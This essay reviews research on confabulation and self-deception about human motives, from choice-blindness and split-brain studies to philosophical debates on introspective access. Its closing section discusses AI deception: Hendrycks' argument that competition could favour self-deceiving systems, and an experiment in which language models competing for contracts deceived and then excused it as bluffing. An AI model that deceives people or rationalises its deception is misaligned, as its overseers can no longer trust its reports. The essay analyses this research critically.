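Group averages can't show which individuals gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by secretly changing the outcome of individual choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

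Participants noticed the swap immediately on 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was no more than 26 per cent when all forms of detection, such as remarks in a later interview, were included. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.

Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face in their hand, as someone would by praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour without realising that it is made up. Other participants described the face they had chosen, such as by mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces that participants had chosen.

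The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the swap but were afraid to say so. The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory's face-choosing task. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports that people who had chosen between two jams or two teas detected no more than a third of swaps, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, or between teas that smelled of mango and Pernod. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments, and notes that many people miss such swaps even when researchers account for attention and engagement.

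These explanations were false because the participants had not made the choices they were explaining. Someone who has forgotten which face she picked may look at the one in her hand and say what she likes about it. That doesn't show that she misunderstands the choices she does make. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that confabulation is normal even for ordinary choices, because the two sets of explanations were so similar. The similarity supports a narrower conclusion, that a confident and detailed explanation may be inaccurate.

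Nobody gains socially by claiming to prefer dark hair, and the experiment did not vary what participants would lose by giving the true reason. It therefore shows that people confabulate when they have nothing to hide, as one would expect if they lack access to their own reasons.

### What split-brain patients can establish

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. After the operation, the halves can no longer share this information. In most patients, only the left half controls speech.

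Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left. They asked him to pick related pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled his speech had received no information about the snow.

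One clear case is enough to show that a person can fluently explain an action whose cause is unavailable to the system that controls speech. To that extent, it supports the press-secretary model. Estimating how often people confabulate would require more patients, and even a large number of them might not resemble the rest of the population, because all of them had severe epilepsy and surgeons had cut a connection that is intact in other people. A healthy brain could have passed on the information about the snow, so something else would have to keep a motive from reaching speech in healthy people.

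P.S. also wasn't hiding anything embarrassing when he explained the shovel. He lacked access to his motive because of surgery, and his case is not evidence that people are more likely to lose access to motives they would be ashamed of.

### Avoiding someone when there is an excuse

People had no reason to hide most of the influences discussed so far. Melvin Snyder and colleagues (1979), in *Avoidance of the Handicapped*, studied one that most people would be ashamed of. Participants could watch a film in either of two places. Someone with a visible disability sat in one, and someone without a disability sat in the other. Both were working with the researchers. The two screens showed the same film in one condition and different films in the other.

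Participants mostly sat away from the disabled person when the two screens showed different films, but not when both showed the same film. The researchers varied which film played on which side, so a general preference for one of the films can't explain the avoidance. Choosing the other seat could pass for a preference in films when the films differed, but would have looked like avoidance when they were the same.

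Strategic accounts predict this variation with social stakes, but the variation was in what people did, not in how they explained it. A participant who knew that she felt uncomfortable and wanted nobody to notice would have behaved in the same way. To show that she was ignorant of her motive, researchers would need to find that she sincerely believed the film was her reason for choosing. She might even be partly right. If her discomfort made the other film seem more interesting, she could have gone to watch it in good faith, like the advisers who came to favour an asset after someone offered them a commission.

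In 1983, Bernstein and colleagues used the same design to study attraction. Men were more likely to sit beside an attractive woman when a different film was playing there, which gave them another reason to choose the seat. People seem to use such excuses to approach others as well as to avoid them. Both experiments used small samples by today's standards, and the second supports the general idea but does not directly replicate the first.

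### Flipping a coin and taking the better task

*In a Very Different Voice* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports a study of whether people want to be fair or only to appear fair. Each participant privately assigned one task to herself and another to a stranger, who would think chance had decided. One task offered raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers supplied a coin and suggested that flipping it would be a fair way to decide.

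In a study of 20 people, ten flipped the coin and ten did not. In each group, nine gave themselves the better task. If everyone who flipped had obeyed the coin, the chance of it favouring at least nine of the ten would have been 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. On average, the coin should have favoured five of them, which suggests that about four people lost the toss and took the better task anyway.

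People who had flipped the coin and taken the better task still considered their decision more moral than did people who had taken it without flipping. In further experiments published in 1999, Batson and colleagues labelled the coin's sides to prevent confusion about what each side meant, and the bias remained. It disappeared when participants decided in front of a mirror.

The participants' moral judgments flattered them, as strategic accounts predict. The mirror drew people's attention to themselves without giving anyone else new information, so its effect fits the concern for self-image that self-signalling models assume.

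It is less clear what the participants did not know. Someone who flips a coin and sees it land the wrong way knows, at least for a moment, that she has lost. She may then decide that the first flip was only for practice, or take the raffle tickets knowing exactly why and still think flipping showed some regard for fairness. The experiments measured how moral people thought their decision was, not their reasons for ignoring the coin. The 1999 experiments repeated the main finding, but they came from the same research group, and few people flipped the coin in each condition.

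### Shifting one's tolerance of cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked people about a possible hidden aim. In their experiment, 38 undergraduates shifted their tolerance of cold water in whichever direction they had learned was a sign of a healthy heart. The website Exploring Your Mind reports that 29 of the 38 denied trying to influence the result, and that 60 per cent of these 29 believed their hearts were healthy. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky took this as evidence that people had deceived themselves about what they were trying to do.

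The shift can't be due to a general effect of exercise, because its direction depended on which answer was good news. The denials are harder to interpret. Some of the 29 may not have shifted, in which case they were telling the truth. Others may have been embarrassed to admit trying to cheat on a medical test. People may also be unable to tell whether an expectation has changed how much pain they can bear, even when they don't care about the result.

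The 29 who denied trying to change their tolerance were more optimistic about their hearts than those who admitted trying. This fits strategic ignorance, because a result is good news only to someone who thinks she did not produce it deliberately. But anyone who really hadn't tried would also have had better grounds for optimism. A useful comparison would be a group whose tolerance shifted because of a neutral expectation. If these people denied the influence just as often, lack of access to the causes of their own behavior would be enough to explain the denials.

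In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) argues against treating self-deception as if one person were deceiving another. In a passage that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec quote, he explains the cold-water results by saying that a single wish to be healthy led the students both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they were not trying.

*Effort denial in self-deception* describes a later experiment with a similar result. Women changed their pain tolerance in the direction that signalled good skin in the future, but their judgments of how hard they had tried went the opposite way. If they had simply not known how hard they were trying, one would expect these judgments to be unrelated to what they did. A bias against admitting effort would explain the reversal. However, if the hope of good news made the pain easier to bear, holding out longer might really have felt like less effort.

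This study proposes that people partly believe they freely chose an act and partly believe that something outside their conscious control produced it, and that they can then give more weight to whichever explanation suits them. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, make a related distinction between intervention and observation. Reading a barometer is an observation and tells you about the weather, but pushing its needle to "fair" is an intervention and tells you nothing about it. The students treated a number they had influenced as if they had only observed it.

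Sloman and colleagues argue that people can deceive themselves about their aims only when the situation is vague enough to leave those aims open to interpretation. They tested the idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots. Their conclusion doesn't settle whether people's ignorance of their motives is strategic or honest, because vagueness also makes it harder for an honest person to know what she is doing.

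In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an imaginary election. More of them said they would if they had read a theory that let them treat their own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too, even though the theory did not make their vote more likely to affect the result. This supports the finding that people choose acts for what the acts indicate, but it doesn't test whether they know they are doing so.

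### Objections to the evidence for limited access

In 2014, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed claims about unconscious influences on decisions and concluded that many of them rested on poor measures of awareness. They proposed that researchers should ask about awareness in a way that is

- reliable, so that pressures such as the wish to please the experimenter do not distort the answers
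- relevant, so that the questions concern the information that really guided the decision
- immediate, so that people do not have time to forget
- sensitive, so that the conditions help people to report whatever they know

The stocking study does badly on relevance. Suppose a shopper compares the first two pairs, keeps the one she prefers, compares it with the third, and then compares the winner with the fourth. The pairs are identical, so each comparison is effectively a coin toss. The first pair has to win three comparisons, a one-in-eight chance, while the last has to win only one, a one-in-two chance. The last pair is therefore four times as likely to be chosen as the first, even though the shopper has no preference for the right-hand side.

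This calculation is only an illustration, and nobody recorded how the shoppers compared the stockings. But if they did something like this, a woman who said the last pair felt finer was correctly reporting what decided her choice, even though the difference she felt was imaginary. Position would have affected her only through the order in which she examined the stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics who rely on this study have misidentified what introspection should be able to detect.

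Early critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The critics reanalysed data from a related study by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that participants had access to the causes of their judgments.

### Reporting how one weighed the options

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), studied choices between options with several features, such as homes to rent. In the standard model of such choices, the value of an option is

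V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is how well the option does on one of nine features and each w is how much that feature matters to the person.

Suppose someone choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. The first home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.715. The second scores 0.4 and 1.0, so its value is 0.5, and she chooses the first. If her weights were swapped, the values would be 0.33 and 0.83, and she would choose the second. Morris and colleagues observed 100 choices per person, so they could estimate each person's weights and compare them with the weights that person later reported.

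They also allowed for people who used simpler methods, such as deciding by a single feature. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full formula, but only 40 per cent of these participants did. In those earlier studies, someone who used a simpler method could have described it correctly and still appeared to be wrong.

The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Excluding people who had used a single feature, and so had an easy task, lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly identified their whole method of choosing, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

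Morris and colleagues tested whether people could have worked out their weights from their own choices, as an outsider would. They showed each person's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than those of the people who had made the choices. This counts against the view that people explain their own behaviour only as a stranger would. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own weights, which is some evidence that they weren't drawing on memories of similar decisions.

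The results surprised other researchers. A group of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. But individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

The task made awareness relatively easy because participants saw the features in a table and were told to pay attention to how they chose. In the stocking study, by contrast, nobody had listed position as a quality of the stockings. People may therefore know how much weight they gave to the features they considered, but not what else influenced their judgment.

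Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choices, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9 per cent of the 471 participants correctly named the feature that had mattered most in their choices. There were nine features, so a random guess would have been right about 11 per cent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that measuring an individual's weights accurately required a large number of choices. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have been right about what mattered to them when the estimates were wrong. People may also want to seem sensible about food. If they overstated how much they cared about nutrition and understated how much they cared about taste, their errors would be flattering, and researchers could test whether the errors increased in front of a doctor.

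People have little reason to be ashamed of why they chose a home or film, so accurate reports about these choices are compatible with strategic ignorance. They are, however, evidence against the idea that people never have access to the reasons for their choices. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may be less accurate about social choices, because they may want to stay ignorant of their biases or may be unwilling to admit them. Researchers could use the same method to test this by having people choose between flatmates who differ in tidiness, rent and ethnic background. If ignorance is strategic, people should be better than observers at reporting how much tidiness mattered to them, but no better at reporting how much ethnic background did.

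Even an accurate report of this kind may leave out the motive. A woman may know that location mattered most when she chose her flat, and say that she wanted a short journey to work, when she was actually drawn to the area because her former husband lived there. The researchers would count her answer as correct because the weight she reported for location matched the weight it had in her choices.

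## How far reports about one's own motives can be trusted

Most listeners have no experiment to check when someone tells them why she acted. They have her word and whatever they know of her conduct. A sceptic can argue that her word should count for little if it flatters her, even if she is sincere:

1. Accurate self-report was not always what paid. Sometimes a person did better by giving a creditable but false account of her motives.
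2. Selection or learning therefore left people inclined to report creditable motives whether or not they have them.
3. People cannot correct this by looking inward, so they believe their false reports as sincerely as their true ones.
4. A report is evidence of a motive only to the extent that people who have the motive are more likely to give the report than people who don't.
5. Sincere reports of creditable motives are therefore weak evidence of creditable motives.

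### What a report is worth

The fourth step follows from the rules of probability, and an example shows how much the earlier steps have to establish. A man has helped his neighbour move house. Before he explains himself, a listener thinks it equally likely that his motive was kind or selfish. Suppose that kind helpers say they acted out of kindness 95 per cent of the time, and that selfish helpers say so with probability s. If he says he acted out of kindness, the probability that he did is

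0.95 / (0.95 + s).

The table shows the result for three values of s. The last column assumes that everyone who does not report kindness admits to a selfish motive.

| Selfish helpers who report kindness | Probability of kindness after a report of kindness | Probability of selfishness after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 66% | 91% |
| 90% | 51% | 67% |

If selfish helpers nearly always claim to be kind, that claim shifts a listener's belief about a helper's motives by about one point, while an admission of selfishness shifts it by 17. But only 7.5 per cent of all helpers would make such an admission, so the listener will seldom hear one.

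An admission of selfishness is weaker evidence if kind people make it too. Some people wave away thanks by saying they only wanted to get out of the house. If 10 per cent of kind helpers did this, they would admit to selfishness as often as the selfish helpers in the last row, and the listener would learn nothing from either answer. If 20 per cent did, an admission would make it more likely that the man was kind. Someone may also admit to a small selfish motive and leave out a larger one. The nephew who hopes to inherit his aunt's house could say he visits her for the cooking.

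The sceptic's conclusion is about sincere reports, so suppose the listener can rule out lying. In the last row, 90 of every 100 selfish helpers claim to be kind. If 85 of them believe it and 5 are lying, ruling out the liars raises the probability that a helper who claims to be kind is kind from 51 to only 53 per cent. If instead 10 believe it and 80 are lying, the probability rises to 90 per cent. Knowing that a report is sincere therefore helps the listener much more when most false reports are lies than when most are honest mistakes.

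Even if the sceptical argument is right that a man's report of his own kindness is weak evidence, the report is not evidence that he was selfish. A listener who was already 90 per cent sure that the man was kind should still be about 90 per cent sure after hearing it.

### How well the steps hold up

The claim that accurate self-report was not always advantageous is easy to accept because it leaves open how often it was. People who work together need to know what the others want. *Self-Knowledge* describes the philosopher McGeer's view that someone who says she wants to go to the beach also commits herself to acting like a person who wants to go. Others can then plan around her. If her stated motives never matched her conduct, they would stop relying on what she said, so accuracy must often have benefited people.

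The second step is harder to defend. If seeming kind is an advantage, selection could have made people kinder, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest, or made them lie more calmly. The measured effects are also modest. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, expecting to persuade someone raised people's confidence in their test results by four to six points. If the same pressure raised the share of selfish helpers who claim kindness from 10 to 16 per cent, a listener who heard a helper claim kindness could still be 86 per cent sure that the helper was kind. But effects measured over a few minutes in a laboratory may be a poor guide to habits built up over a lifetime.

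The sceptic does not really need this step. People who cannot detect their motives and guess respectable ones will also claim to be kind whether or not they are, so the conclusion could be true even if Trivers is wrong about why people make such mistakes. The conclusion depends much more on the third step, which philosophers disagree about.

### Whether people have special access to their motives

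In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive…*, Carruthers (2011) argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. This faculty works from what the senses provide, which in a person's own case includes silent speech and mental images as well as behaviour, but never the judgement or desire itself. *Self-Knowledge* illustrates this kind of view with an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor. A woman standing by her son's crib finds the words "have another" running through her mind, and she still has to work out whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming.

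People rarely notice that they are interpreting themselves. Carruthers thinks this is because the faculty that does the interpreting follows two rules of thumb: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is, and if she thinks she is not, she is not. A listener slows down and considers other readings when another person's words are ambiguous or a misunderstanding could have serious consequences. When she interprets her own words, she stops at the first reading because of these rules. She can therefore be wrong about her motive without feeling any doubt, even if no part of her mind is hiding it.

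This only partly supports the third step, because Carruthers accepts that people's reports of their own attitudes are generally reliable. Interpretation can be accurate, and people usually have more evidence about themselves than about anyone else.

A commentator on Carruthers's essay objects that hearing "university fees should not be raised" in her head shows a person what she believes only if such sentences usually match her beliefs. It is hard to see how she could have learned that they do without some other way of knowing her beliefs. Carruthers can reply that a reliable process gives people knowledge even if they cannot show that it is reliable. This answers the objection but leaves open how reliable the process is for embarrassing motives.

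Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, treats doubts about motives as already familiar and argues that people are also poor judges of their current conscious experience. Most people believe they see a wide area clearly at any moment. He describes a test devised by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone stares straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the side at arm's length. She has to bring it almost to the centre of her vision before she can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel suspects that people overestimate this area because they look directly at each object as they ask themselves whether it is clear.

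Schwitzgebel's argument matters for motives because he doubts that people can be sure even of what they are feeling. If he is right, the nephew could be wrong about feeling affection and no greed when he arrives, as well as about what causes his visits. Schwitzgebel's wife sometimes remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He looks inward and sincerely reports no anger, but he believes that she is usually right.

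The anecdote assumes that his wife reads him correctly, which seems hard to prove. *Self-Knowledge* calls this the problem of calibration. Researchers can identify a feeling from outside only by first relying on people's reports of it. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt examined introspective reports together in a 2007 book and still disagreed at the end about how far to trust them. A review of Schwitzgebel's later book, *Perplexities of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also notes that he leaves "unreliable" as an intuitive notion. The listener in the example needs to know how often such reports are wrong. Motives are easier to check in one respect, because researchers can change the incentive and see whether the behaviour changes.

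Simler and Hanson make the broadest claim, that hidden motives are pervasive in everyday life and in institutions such as medicine and education. But many of the motives they describe are distal pressures behind a behaviour rather than the aims that guide the person, so a patient who says she wants to get well may still be right about her own aim. Their evidence therefore does not show the high rate of misreporting that the sceptical argument needs.

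Defenders of privileged access think people have a way of knowing their own minds that no observer shares. In one version, which *Self-Knowledge* traces to Gareth Evans, someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world, not about herself. Richard Moran argues that this method gives her knowledge because her attitudes respond to her reasons, so she settles what she believes by weighing them. In *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling (2018) extends the defence to why people act, arguing that they have privileged access to a key explanation of their attitudes and actions. Most philosophers deny that people have any special access to why they act.

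Some psychological evidence favours the defenders. Wilson conceded in 2002 that he and Nisbett had been wrong about responses that the conscious self causes, and that people do have privileged access to the causes of those responses. The home-buyers studied by Morris and colleagues were also better than paid observers at describing how they had weighed size or location.

The two sides may be right about different things. The manager who wants her rival's department closed can know, without studying her own behaviour, that she regards the savings as a reason to close it. But she cannot learn from this whether the savings would have impressed her if a friend had run the department. Keeling argues that people have access to a key explanation, which need not be the complete one.

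Thinking about the reasons may also produce a new answer. Critics of Evans's method point out that asking people whether they believe something can lead them to make up their minds on the spot. If a director asks the manager in June why she proposed the closure in March, she may honestly list points she first thought of in May.

Some philosophers combine the two views and hold that people sometimes read their own minds directly and sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers objects that none of these philosophers has explained when people do which. Without that explanation, a listener who knows that some reports come from direct reading still cannot tell whether he is hearing one of them.

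### Whether the argument undermines itself

The claim that people do not know their own motives also applies to the theorists who make it. In *Is Robert Trivers Deceiving Himself about Evolutionary Psychology's Flaws?*, published in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan complains that Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools* (2011) gives no criterion for deciding who is fooling himself. Horgan says Trivers confesses to many deceptions in his private life but is confident that he can tell truth from falsehood in science.

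Readers can assess the sceptical argument without trusting that Trivers sincerely wants the truth. If it depended on that trust, it would defeat itself. A theorist who mainly wanted to look shrewd could still offer good evidence, which others could examine without knowing his motives. Hidden motives are more dangerous in the choice of examples, since someone who enjoys exposing hypocrisy will tend to collect cases of it.

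Some of the evidence is more vulnerable to the objection because it depends on introspective reports. Trivers says that C did not enter his mind until he reached B, but he may have thought of C on the way and forgotten. Experiments that rely on people's denials have the same problem, since researchers usually have to take someone's word that she was unaware of her motive. If introspective reports were worthless, nobody could tell ignorance of a motive from a lie about it, so the argument works only if they are poor evidence about motives but reasonable evidence about awareness.

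The theory can also make its supporters too quick to dismiss disagreement. Horgan reports that Trivers accuses cultural anthropologists of rejecting biological explanations for political reasons. Horgan replies that some of them, such as Clifford Geertz, sincerely believed that these explanations neglect cultural diversity. Under Trivers's theory, Geertz's sincerity would prove little about his motives, but whether he was right depends on facts about cultures, not on why he held his view.

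An accuser makes the same mistake if he takes an admission of selfishness as confirmation and a denial as a sign of self-deception. He would become more certain whatever he heard, which the rules of probability do not allow. In the last row of the table, an admission raises the probability of selfishness from 50 to 67 per cent, so a denial has to lower it, to just under 49. The two figures average 50 when weighted by how often the listener will hear each answer, just as the tipster's two forecasts averaged to the bettor's original estimate. A denial counts against a person only if selfish people deny more often than kind people do, and in that case an admission has to count in her favour.

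An angry denial does not by itself show that someone has a hidden motive, since people also have good reason to be angry when they are falsely accused. It would be evidence if people who had the motive got angry more often than people wrongly accused of having it.

### Which reports to trust, and how to check them

People's reports about their own motives deserve the most trust when they consciously weighed the factor they mention and had little to gain by mentioning it. The choices between homes in the study by Morris and colleagues meet both conditions. An admission that hurts the speaker also deserves weight, unless modesty or fashion makes such admissions common. When someone reports a flattering motive in an embarrassing matter, a listener needs other evidence.

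The most direct way to check a reported motive is to change the incentive or the audience and see whether behavior changes. Two experiments did this, relying on what people did rather than on what they said about their motives. In Melvin Snyder's experiment, people mostly avoided sitting with a disabled person when the choice of films gave them an excuse, but not otherwise. In the experiment by Jordan and colleagues, people were more willing to help without checking the cost when others would know.

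Such a check can be much stronger evidence than a report. Suppose the helpful neighbour has claimed to be kind, which leaves the listener thinking there is a 51 per cent chance that he is, and he later goes on helping where nobody can find out. If 80 per cent of kind helpers would do this and only 20 per cent of selfish ones, the probability that he is kind rises to 81 per cent. Asking him again would add almost nothing, since whatever led him to his first answer would probably lead him to the second.

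If he stops helping, the result is harder to interpret, because he may have wanted both to be kind and to be thanked, with neither motive enough on its own. Stopping would then show that the thanks mattered to him, but not that his kindness was false. A person may also keep helping after the thanks stop because they haven't noticed yet, or out of habit.

People who know someone well can sometimes see what that person misses. The psychologist Simine Vazire tested this in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) by comparing how 165 people behaved in a series of tests with personality ratings from the people themselves, their friends and strangers. People judged their own anxiety and related traits best, their friends judged traits related to intellect best, and all three groups judged extraversion about equally well. Vazire suggests that outsiders cannot easily see anxiety, while people find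 it hard to be objective about qualities they badly want to have.

By that reasoning, a person has an advantage in judging her own motives because they are hard for others to see, but when a motive is embarrassing, her friends have the advantage of being more objective about it. The manager's colleagues may therefore be better judges of her ambition than of whether she was bored or tired when she wrote the proposal. Vazire studied lasting traits, not the reasons for particular acts, so applying the findings to motives needs a separate test. Loyalty can also bias friends' judgements, and friends may only be repeating what the person has told them.

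People also give different answers once they have something to justify. Carruthers describes a standard experiment in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some believe they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they are writing freely. Only the second group afterwards reports weaker opposition to the increase, or even support for it, although its essays are typically no better argued than the first group's.

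Related studies suggest that these students are looking for relief. Those who believe they chose to write the essay feel bad about it, and the feeling fades once they have expressed an attitude that fits what they wrote. If the questionnaire offers several ways to feel better, they take whichever comes first. When they are first asked how important the subject is, they call it unimportant, though they rated it highly a few weeks earlier. They then report that they oppose the increase as much as ever and that they were fully responsible for the essay.

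Carruthers concludes that the students have not changed their minds before they answer, since their attitudes do not shift unless someone gives them a chance to express those attitudes. A critic could reply that the question itself prompts a real change of mind. In either case, an answer given after the essay is a poor guide to what the student thought before writing it, and the earlier survey is a better one. These studies concern attitudes, but a person explaining a questionable act is in a similar position.

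The directors could ask the manager to write down her criteria for closing a department before anyone knows which departments are at risk. If her later proposal ignores those criteria, they have some evidence that she had another motive. But writing the criteria down might make her feel bound to follow them. The comparison would then be a poor measure of her motives, though the directors would probably be glad that she followed the criteria.

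A person can also try to check her motives on her own by vividly imagining a future situation and noticing how it makes her feel. *Self-Knowledge* cites 1999 research by Schultheiss and Brunstein which suggests that people can detect unconscious motives this way. The nephew could imagine that his aunt has left the house to her church and that he is about to visit her on Sunday as usual. If the visit suddenly seems a nuisance, he may have been visiting partly for the house. But the method relies on his noticing his own feelings, and Schwitzgebel expects people to make mistakes about those. The nephew would therefore do better to treat the result as a reason to look at his past visits than as an answer.

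### Artificial systems that report on themselves

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends Trivers's theory to artificial intelligence. He imagines that developers can examine a system's beliefs and ensure it reports them honestly. If competition favoured systems that seemed harmless, a system might come to believe that a dangerous plan was safe. It would then mislead people about what it was doing even though it reported its belief truthfully. Hendrycks gives no example of such a system, and his argument depends on competition favouring false belief over well-hidden knowledge, which is also the doubtful step in the human case.

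Later studies have found deception in AI systems, but the evidence of self-deception is weak. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues among the evidence that language models conceal their intentions or failures. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, language models competed for contracts, revised their strategies and then judged whether their own statements had been deceptive. Models that revised freely, or under instructions to be honest, recognised every statement that an automated auditor had classed as deceptive. When the researchers encouraged deception, two models missed about 30 per cent of the statements classed as deceptive, which Ying and colleagues interpret as a step towards self-deception. However, they studied only what the models wrote, and each model's instructions still contained the true facts about its skills and prices.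 In the self-assessments printed in the paper, the models admit the deception and excuse it, for example as ordinary bluffing, which is rationalisation rather than false belief. The failure to label other statements as deceptive could itself be deception, or could reflect a narrower idea of what counts as deceptive.
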